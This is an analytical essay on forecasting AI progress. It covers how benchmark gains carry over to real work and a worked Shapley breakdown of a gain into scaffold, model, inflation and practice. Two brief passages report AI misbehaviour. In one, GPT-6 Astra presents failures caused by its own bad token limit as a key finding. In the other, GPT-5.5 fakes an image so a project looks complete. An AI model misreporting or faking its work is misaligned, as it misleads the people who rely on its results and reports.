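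Loss also misses a large part of recent progress. Anthropic has published its own falling loss curve, and Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning.

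Ivanov found, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, that among open reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores did (95% interval 35% to 75%). About half of the trend in the index therefore came from something other than better pretraining. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason would have this effect, but so would practice at the types of task in the benchmarks. Evaluators can use loss to confirm the half that comes from pretraining, but they still need fresh questions and control benchmarks to find out how much of the other half reflects general ability.

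The measures have recently diverged in the other direction too. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a December 2026 research note in which METR tries to explain why OpenAI's loss broke with its earlier trend while the ECI and METR's own capability index did not. METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If that is right, the measured gain from a better base model depends on the inference budget used in the evaluation.

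## From benchmark gains to results in real work

A gain that carries over to other benchmarks doesn't necessarily carry over to people's work. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a fixed grader, while a working programmer also has to follow a project's conventions, satisfy colleagues and notice when the instructions are wrong. Researchers therefore measure usefulness separately, mostly in four ways. They have experts review work that has already passed automatic tests. They run randomized trials in which people do some tasks with AI and others without it. They ask judges to compare a model's work with a paid professional's, ideally without telling them which is which. They also study records of what people did with AI in their ordinary jobs.

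### Code that passes the tests but not the review

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a review of 296 AI-written code changes for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, judged whether they would merge each one. Five models, ranging from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the changes, which covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from a model.

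Maintainers' decisions about which changes to accept are partly a matter of taste. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the models' scores on the automatic tests (standard error 2.7). Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

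Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. A yes-or-no decision doesn't show progress from the first kind to the second. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was hardly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many tasks where the older model's changes had failed the tests, Opus 4's were rejected only for poor code quality.

The gap may be wider on larger tasks. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an agent whose code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later review. But the earlier evaluation covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the code.

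All these verdicts apply to first attempts. A human programmer usually revises after getting comments, and METR thinks better prompts or feedback could fix many of the problems.

### A lower level or a slower rise

For a forecaster, the size of the gap matters less than whether it grows. Let $B_t$ be the benchmark score at time $t$ and $W_t$ the success rate in real work. Two simple relationships are

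$$W_t = B_t - g \qquad \text{or} \qquad W_t = k\,B_t$$

Suppose the benchmark score rises from 40% to 60%. If success in real work stays below the score by a constant gap $g$ of 20 points, it rises from 20% to 40%, so only the level of the forecast needs correcting. If success is instead a constant share $k$ of the score, say one half, it rises from 20% to 30%. That is half as steep, so the slope of the forecast needs correcting too.

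METR estimates that the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20 points. The estimate depends on which models and projects it includes. Among models that set records when they came out, the gap was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the test score, though not significantly.

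Even if the difference is real, the code that passes isn't necessarily getting worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, a rise from 32% to 66% in about 15 months. Averaged over the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was about 57% of the test score. If that share had stayed constant, the rise in test scores would have widened the gap between the two rates by about 12 points a year, slightly more than METR measured. The trend estimate corresponds to a carry-over ratio of about two thirds, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 1.

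Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a much stronger conclusion from the same five models, that LLMs had not improved at programming for over a year. The blog's author predicted each model's acceptance rate from the other four, and a flat line had a smaller squared error (0.0100) than a rising one (0.0129). With five noisy points, though, this test favors a flat line, because a rising line has to extrapolate whenever the first or last model is left out. The flat line would also mean that nothing had improved since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although METR saw a large increase from that model to the next. Five models are too few to show either a halt or a slowdown.

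The gap looks larger when measured in time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon is about 50 minutes based on the automatic tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both estimates are rough because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't vary enough in length. If the ratio of about six held for every model, time horizons would grow at the same rate by either standard, but those based on maintainers' decisions would lag behind. A factor of six is about 2.6 doublings, so the lag would be about nine months if horizons double every three and a half months, or a year and a half if they double every seven.

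### Developers with and without AI

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known evidence that models with high benchmark scores can fail to help with real work. The leading models at the time could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, but experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). Economists had predicted that they would take 39% less time, and machine learning researchers 38% less, according to the trial's abstract as quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The data are from February to June 2025, so they are now weak evidence about current tools.

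METR (2026) began a follow-up trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose whether developers could use AI on each task. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result is clearly different from no effect.

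METR regards these figures as a likely lower bound, because developers kept the work best suited to AI out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If this developer had one such task and 80 hours of ordinary work on which AI saves 4%, AI would save 21% of the full 100 hours, but a trial that included only the ordinary work would measure a saving of 4%.

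Other developers refused to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably led more of them to refuse. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their time hard to record. METR believes that AI was probably speeding these developers up by early 2026, but treats the trial as very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

### Time savings in records of use

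Amy Deng of METR tried a cheaper method in February 2026, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded. Deng measured the time people spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. Dividing the estimated time by the measured time gave a time savings factor of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

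Deng treats these estimates as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain, for three reasons. First, people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, and saving ten hours on an unimportant tool is less valuable than ten hours of their usual work. In one sample of eight code changes, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time. Second, in 34 checks, the model's estimates were usually higher than the staff's, typically within a factor of two or three. Third, the staff specialize in their tasks, so they would have needed less time than a generic engineer.

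Transcripts also leave out the rest of the day. Someone who spends half of it with Claude Code at a fourfold saving, and the other half in meetings, gets

$$0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2.5$$

times as much done. This error can also run the other way, since the transcripts don't include help from other AI tools.

The person with the largest saving kept more than two main agents running at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Developers in METR's trials worked on one task at a time, so the trials would have missed most of this benefit. Deng cautions that the extra tasks people take on by running several agents may be less valuable.

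Company-wide records have the same weakness on a larger scale. *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agents now log 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. METR's *Notes* summarizes Thomas Kwa's argument that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone speed up researchers by more than two times. The eightfold increase in code is compatible with the smaller speedup if much of the additional code is worth less.

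### Freelance projects at professional quality

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an agent can complete a real paid commission. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page lists 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Together they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, valued at over $140,000. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

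*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark of the same name, on which the best agent at the time scored 2.5%. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety) gives the results up to mid-2026, and *The Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the newest result, from Anthropic's published comparisons.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate (%) |
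|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best at release | 2.5 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 |

Over part of this period, scores on SWE-bench Verified, an ordinary benchmark, rose at a similar rate to those on the Remote Labor Index, but from a far higher level. The best SWE-bench Verified score was 80.9% in early 2026, and Tech Jack Solutions (2026) lists 95.5% for Fable 5. The gain was 14.6 points or 1.6 logits, compared with 11.6 points or 1.5 logits on the Remote Labor Index. A forecaster who assumed similar rates of improvement would have done well, even though the levels alone, 95.5% and 15.8%, suggest that the benchmark has little to do with paid work. The match may be partly luck, since the tasks are so different, and Fable 5 must have passed many of the SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI considers faulty.

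By November, the relation had reversed. The Remote Labor Index rose another 25.5 points, while SWE-bench Verified could rise by at most 4.5. The automation rate has doubled about every three months, but two more doublings would take it past 100%, so that pace has to end soon.

Better models explain only part of the rise. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety ran each model in its developer's own coding scaffold, with an added tool for operating graphical programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent critiqued the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Fable 5 scored 15.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%. Only the budget differed between their setups, so comparing these two scores gives better evidence of progress in the models than comparing the 2026 results with those from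 2025.

General ability doesn't seem to fully explain automation rates either. Hinchcliffe gives ECI scores of about 174 for Fable 5.2 and 169 for GPT-6 Astra, with overlapping margins of error, but automation rates of 41.3% and 20.8%. With 240 projects, a difference of 20 percentage points is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Fable may be better at the visual and computer work these projects need, or it may have had a more generous setup.

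Time horizons transfer poorly to these projects too. In the mid-2026 results, models did not succeed less often on projects that take people longer. They could do some digital art that takes a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't calculate a time horizon from the index.

### An automatic judge with a growing error

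Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would. It adjusted the judge's threshold on four earlier agents until the judge matched the human acceptance rate of 3.3%. Then it tried the judge on two newer models:

| | Human evaluators (%) | AI judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier agents | 3.3 | about 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 | 17.9 |
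| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 | 18.8 |

The AI judge ranked models well but greatly overstated their improvement. From the earlier agents to the average of the two newer ones, the rate from human evaluation rose by 4 points, while the judge's rose by about 15. The judge's error on the earlier agents was close to zero, so a forecaster who had checked it only on those agents would have trusted it. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that didn't match its 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges, like the agents, are weak at operating the software needed to do so.

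OpenAI's GDPval, which tests models on professional work products, has a milder version of this problem. Its automatic grader agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other.

GDPval also raises the question of which work to count. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing a benchmark's fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate and covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology. That selection suits forecasts of where the best models will earn money, but the fields with the most workers matter more for forecasting effects on overall employment, even if AI can do little in them yet.

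### Checkable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on those improvements. If they are right about the chasm, gains on automatically graded benchmarks will carry over less and less to open-ended work.

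A plausible mechanism is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work also fit this. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models by the standards they apply to employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard.

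These results show that a gap exists, but showing that it is growing requires scores on both kinds of task at two dates. Comparing the Remote Labor Index with SWE-bench Verified suggests that the gap is shrinking instead. The Remote Labor Index trailed by 77 points in early 2026 and by 80 in the middle of the year, but by at most 59 in November, even if SWE-bench Verified had reached 100%. The trend is less clear on the logit scale, which stretches out scores near 100%.

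The index mixes open-ended work with web apps and data analysis, which may have contributed more than their share of the rise. Developers may also have started training their models on similar commissions. Still, a rise from 4% to 41% within a year, mostly on projects that no simple test can grade, is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress on open-ended work is lagging. Kapoor and colleagues' point about organizations could still hold, since a company can take years to reorganize around work that an agent already does well.

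### Usefulness that benchmarks miss

Benchmarks can also make models look less useful than they are. The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for a project that is nearly good enough, even if a designer could finish it in an hour. SWE-bench Verified consists of small repairs, so it can't measure success on very large jobs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and that they formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A trial that compares how long the same task takes with and without AI would also miss the migrations, because nobody would have attempted them without AI.

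The value of a gain also depends on where it falls. If a task takes $h$ minutes by hand and $c$ minutes to check, and the AI gets it right with probability $p$, trying the AI first takes on average

$$c + (1-p)\,h$$

minutes, assuming that the person starts over after a failure. For a one-hour task with a 15-minute check, AI saves nothing until it succeeds more than 25% of the time. At 50% the average is 45 minutes, at 90% it is 21, and at 100% it is 15. Once the AI is reliable enough, people can also stop checking every result, and the time drops close to zero.

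Hong and colleagues removed one task, chart-making, from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates this task. When such tasks are removed, the test's average score understates progress, because the remaining tasks are the ones that models still fail.

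## One gain broken down step by step, with a forecast

The following example, in which every score is invented, combines the separate measurements in a single calculation. A developer reports that its score on a public benchmark of 500 coding tasks has risen from 50% to 74%. Between the two runs, it switched to a new model and a new scaffold but kept the same prompt, inference budget and grader. A forecaster wants to know how much of the 24-point gap will remain when the same two setups run on next year's coding benchmark, which has different tasks of similar difficulty.

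### Two orders and their average

The two published scores can't separate the model from the scaffold. That takes two more runs, with each model in the other's scaffold:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 58% |
| New model | 62% | 74% |

If the forecaster changes the scaffold first, they attribute 8 points of the gain to the scaffold and the other 16 to the model. If they change the model first, they attribute 12 points to each. The results differ by 4 points because the new model gains more from the new scaffold than the old model does.

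*Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) notes that theory gives no reason to prefer one order, and that a popular solution is to average over all of them. The result is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory. With $S_{mh}$ as the score of model $m$ in scaffold $h$ (0 for old, 1 for new), the scaffold's part $\phi_H$ and the model's part $\phi_M$ are

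$$\phi_H = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{01}-S_{00}) + (S_{11}-S_{10})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(8+12) = 10$$

$$\phi_M = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{10}-S_{00}) + (S_{11}-S_{01})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(12+16) = 14$$

The parts always add up to the whole gain. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses this property to explain why a bank's forecast has changed. Simpler methods don't have this property. Adding each ingredient alone to the old setup raises the score by 8 and 12, a total of 20, while removing each one alone from the new setup lowers it by 12 and 16, a total of 28.

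Researchers have previously used Shapley values to explain AI progress. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) attributed 25% to 70% of most improvements between well-known image classifiers to better algorithms, and the rest to more compute and data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the share due to algorithms had shrunk over time. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) averages two orders, as here, to split gains into a part due to producing readable answers and a part due to the quality of those answers.

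Testing every combination doubles the number of setups with each added ingredient, so six ingredients would need 64. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five scaffold parts on a small model. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, tool use had a Shapley value of 17.7 points and planning −2.9. On GSM8K, the best combination had three parts and scored 43%, while all five scored 24%.

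A Shapley value may also average over setups that nobody wants to use. Someone who already runs the old model in the new scaffold will gain 16 points on this benchmark from the new model, not the average of 14. The average is useful for describing the developer's progress when there is no reason to prefer either order.

### Removing inflation and practice

The forecaster next runs the two full setups on 500 fresh questions. The old one scores 48% and the new one 66%, so the gain is 18 points instead of 24. The forecaster uses the old setup's 2-point drop to estimate how much harder the fresh questions are. The new setup drops 8 points, so the other 6 points are inflation in the public gain.

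Assigning all 6 points to the model assumes that the scaffold helps as much on fresh questions as on public ones. That assumption is plausible if the new model trained on leaked questions and the scaffold contains no rules written for the benchmark. The forecaster can test it by running the two mixed setups on the fresh questions too. If it holds, the old model should score about 56% in the new scaffold, and the new model about 54% in the old one.

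This leaves 8 of the model's 14 points. Suppose that giving both models equal task training reduces the new model's lead by 3 points. Those 3 points count as practice, and the remaining 5 as general ability. The 5 points may overstate general ability, because they also include any practice that the equal training didn't match.

### The weighted forecast

Each part $g_i$ now needs a carry-over ratio $r_i$ for next year's benchmark. The expected carry-over is the sum of the products. With ratios of 0 for inflation, 0.3 for practice, 0.5 for the scaffold and 1 for general ability, it is

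$$\sum_i r_i g_i = 0\cdot 6 + 0.3\cdot 3 + 0.5\cdot 10 + 1\cdot 5 = 10.9$$

The ratios are assumptions, so the forecaster repeats the sum with a low and a high set:

| Part | Points | Low ratio | Central ratio | High ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Practice | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Scaffold | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| General ability | 5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| **Expected carry-over (points)** | | **4.0** | **10.9** | **16.8** |

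In the central case, a little under half of the reported gain lasts. This forecast also depends on the assumption about inflation. If all 6 inflated points belonged to the scaffold, the scaffold's real contribution would be 4 points and that of general ability would be 11, which would raise the central forecast to 13.9.

### Evidence for the ratios

Published results for scaffolds span the whole range from low to high, and some fall outside it. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) took ten scaffolds that automatic methods had tuned with one small model and tested them with two other models. On software repair tasks, the average benefit was close to zero. When the researchers kept the original model but moved the scaffolds from software repair to Terminal-Bench, all ten scored below the untuned scaffold, though some of the differences were within the noise. Results were mixed for scaffolds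 moved from Terminal-Bench to software repair.

One scaffold did help a new model, raising Qwen3-Coder-480B from 13.9% to 21.0% on software repair, largely through an editing tool that avoided errors with quotation marks in shell commands. The researchers suggest that fixes carry over to new models when they address errors common to many models rather than one model's habits. A forecaster who can read the scaffold's code could use this distinction to choose a ratio.

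*MemoHarness* supports a higher ratio. A scaffold tuned on Terminal-Bench raised scores by 8.4 points there and 5.9 points on SWE-bench Pro, a ratio of 0.7. It also raised the Terminal-Bench scores of six other models by 10 points on average. But the Terminal-Bench comparison had only 18 tasks. The SWE-bench Pro gain, from 70.6% to 76.5%, is what one extra success in 17 tasks would produce.

The scaffold ratio can also be negative. When Xia and colleagues tested Meta-Harness, its scaffold gained 2.0 points on the tasks used for tuning and lost 4.1 on DeepSWE, a ratio of about −2. In the invented example, a ratio of −0.4 would reduce the low forecast from 4 points to zero.

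Some evidence also points to a low practice ratio. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) took a model fine-tuned for the scaffold SWE-agent and tested it on a different job, writing a missing method in the web framework Django. The fine-tuned model beat the original when both used the scaffold, but not when both worked without it. This suggests a ratio near zero outside the conditions of practice. Spiesberger and colleagues take a milder view, and their results suggest that benchmark gains in general are partly shallow but not illusory.

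### Which runs to do first

The low and high forecasts are 12.8 points apart. The scaffold ratio accounts for 10 of those points, the practice ratio for 1.8 and the general-ability ratio for 1. The most useful extra measurement is therefore the scaffold's effect on a second coding benchmark.

| Runs | Questions | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Both models in both scaffolds (4 runs) | Public benchmark | The model's and scaffold's parts |
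| The two full setups (2 runs) | Fresh questions | Inflation |
| Both models after equal training, in the old scaffold (2 runs) | Public benchmark | Practice |
| Both models in both scaffolds (4 runs) | Second coding benchmark | The scaffold's carry-over ratio |

This decomposition needs at least the first eight runs. With only those, it assumes that practice adds the same amount to the score in both scaffolds and that the inflation depends only on the model. Running the two mixed setups on the fresh questions as well would test the assumption about inflation.

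The last four runs replace an assumed scaffold ratio with a measured one. They also show how much of the total gain carries over to the second benchmark, so no weighted sum is needed. The decomposition is still useful for forecasting results on a third benchmark or the effect of another scaffold change.

The second benchmark needs to be large. Xia and colleagues' method gained 3.2 points on DeepSWE's 113 tasks (95% interval −2.4 to 8.8) and 5.6 points on Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks (−1.1 to 12.4). A ratio calculated from such gains could easily be zero or more than twice the estimate.

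### Sampling error with 500 questions

So far the example has treated the scores as exact. With 500 questions in each set, and with all runs treated as independent, the standard errors are:

| Quantity | Estimate (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 24 | 3.0 |
| Scaffold's part | 10 | 2.1 |
| Model's part | 14 | 2.1 |
| Interaction | 4 | 4.3 |
| Inflation | 6 | 4.3 |
| Central forecast | 10.9 | 3.3 |

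Both the model and the scaffold clearly helped. The 4-point interaction is smaller than its standard error, so the disagreement between the two orders, which made averaging necessary, could be noise. The 6 points of inflation aren't clearly different from zero either, because that estimate combines the errors of four scores.

The forecast's standard error takes the 3 points of practice and the central ratios as given. It is easiest to calculate after rearranging the sum:

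$$10.9 = 18 - 0.5\cdot 10 - 0.7\cdot 3$$

The forecast is the gain on fresh questions, minus half of the part due to the scaffold and 70% of the part due to practice. Most of its error therefore comes from the two runs on fresh questions. The forecast's 95% interval, about 4.5 to 17.3 points, is as wide as the range of forecasts from the low ratios to the high ones. Sampling error and doubt about the ratios are separate, so the full uncertainty is wider than either range.

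Comparing the setups question by question would reduce the error in the forecast to roughly 2.4 points and the error in the inflation estimate to about 3, if the paired standard error is about the same as that of a single score, as is typical. Halving the remaining sampling error would take four times as many questions.

All these errors apply to what NIST calls generalized accuracy. For accuracy on exactly these 500 tasks, only the variation between repeated runs matters.

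### The same split in logits

On the logit scale, the four public scores become 0, 0.32, 0.49 and 1.05. The scaffold adds 0.32 if it changes first and 0.56 if it changes second, for an average of 0.44. The model adds 0.49 if it changes first and 0.72 if it changes second, for an average of 0.61. The scaffold's share of the gain is 42% on either scale.

The interaction remains too. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, which deals with patients who get one treatment, both or neither, measures an interaction in odds by dividing the odds ratio for both treatments by the product of the two separate odds ratios. Here that gives

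$$\frac{2.85}{1.63 \times 1.38} = 1.26$$

A value of 1 would mean no interaction, and the new model would then have scored about 69% in the new scaffold instead of 74%.

The scales agree because all four scores are near the middle. They would disagree if the scores were instead 80% with neither improvement, 88% with only the new scaffold, 90% with only the new model, and 94% with both. In points, the two improvements would seem to overlap, since their separate gains add up to 18 but together they give only 14. In logits, the interaction would be only −0.05, so almost all of the apparent overlap would come from the 100% ceiling.

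The forecast also needs adjusting if next year's benchmark turns out easier. A rise of 10.9 points from 48% is 0.44 logits. If the old setup starts at 90% on the new benchmark, the same improvement in logits would raise it only to about 93%. A 3-point gain there wouldn't mean that most of the expected improvement had disappeared.

### When the next model does the scaffold's job

The calculation so far compares two existing setups. The new scaffold's gain may not carry over to a third model, which may be able to do on its own what earlier models needed the scaffold for. Suppose the third model scores 80% on the public benchmark in the old scaffold and 81% in the new one. The new scaffold used to add 12 points and now adds 1, so its carry-over ratio to the next model is 1/12, or about 0.08.

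As with a prompt that later models no longer need, the forecaster should neither add the usual 12 points to the 80% nor treat the earlier gain as lost. Switching to the third model adds 18 points with the old scaffold but only 7 with the new one. The 11-point difference is the part of the new scaffold's benefit that the third model provides without it.

The new scaffold was expected to contribute 5 of the 10.9 points on next year's benchmark. If the third model absorbs none of the scaffold's useful functions, people who drop the scaffold lose those 5 points and keep 5.9. If it absorbs all of them, they keep the full 10.9, plus any other gains from that model.

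Anthropic has described a scaffold its engineers built for long programming projects with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish work too early as its input filled up. To prevent this, the scaffold regularly restarted the agent with notes from the previous session. Opus 4.5 mostly did not have this problem, so an engineer removed the restarts. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into short stages. A separate agent that checked the results remained useful only for work at the limit of what the model could do alone. This account rests on one engineer's judgment of a few projects, not on a controlled test.

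*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) provides broader evidence. Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Many of those instructions guarded against mistakes that newer models rarely make.

Absorption may be limited to easier tasks, though. In the GAIA experiment, Starace measured the gap between the best and worst scaffolds for three Claude models. At the easier level, the gap shrank from 25 points for the weakest model to 13 for the next and 3 for the strongest, but at the harder level it was 26, 22 and 28 points. If that pattern is general, scaffolds will remain useful as developers give models harder tasks, even while their old functions become unnecessary.

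### What an outsider can estimate for a closed model

Outsiders can do much of this without access to a model's parameters. If the developer still offers both models through an API, outsiders can measure all four scores themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite independent tests in which the scaffold alone changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points. If the new scaffold works only with the new model, outsiders can't measure the old model's 58% score with the new scaffold. They can then calculate only the split that changes the model first, which attributes 12 points to the model and 12 to the scaffold.

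Outsiders can also write new questions, or have someone else test a model on them. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST announced a program in July 2026 that tests leading models on data hidden from developers. Researchers can contribute their own datasets and receive comparative results.

Finding the cause of inflation is harder. As *LeakScale* explains, even a model that recites an answer word for word may have been able to solve the question anyway. Measuring the effect of exposure requires comparing the model with a version of it trained without that exposure, which only the developer could produce.

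*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) illustrates how much of a benchmark score an outside analysis can explain. A Claude Sonnet model scored 84.0% on GPQA Diamond when only the questions it finished answering were counted. Including the unfinished ones lowers the score to 62.6%, so 21.4 points came from the counting rule, not from leaks. The model's estimated score on newer questions in the same subjects was 54.7%. The remaining 7.9-point gap could come from exposure to GPQA or from a difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions.

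A second estimate, based on how well the model graded answers, was 60.2%, which would attribute only 2.4 points to exposure. For the smaller Claude Haiku, which scored 54.0% with unfinished questions included, the two estimates were 35.3% and 69.1%, so it is unclear even whether its GPQA score was too high or too low. The correction for unfinished answers is therefore much more reliable than the estimate of exposure.

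Outsiders usually can't give the models equal task training. In the example, they would know that the model accounts for 8 points of the gain on fresh questions, but not how much of that comes from practice. With the central ratios, the forecast would be 7.4 points if all 8 came from practice and 13 if all came from general ability. Control benchmarks could narrow that range. If the new model's lead is about as large on coding tasks with an unfamiliar format and grader, the forecast should be closer to 13.
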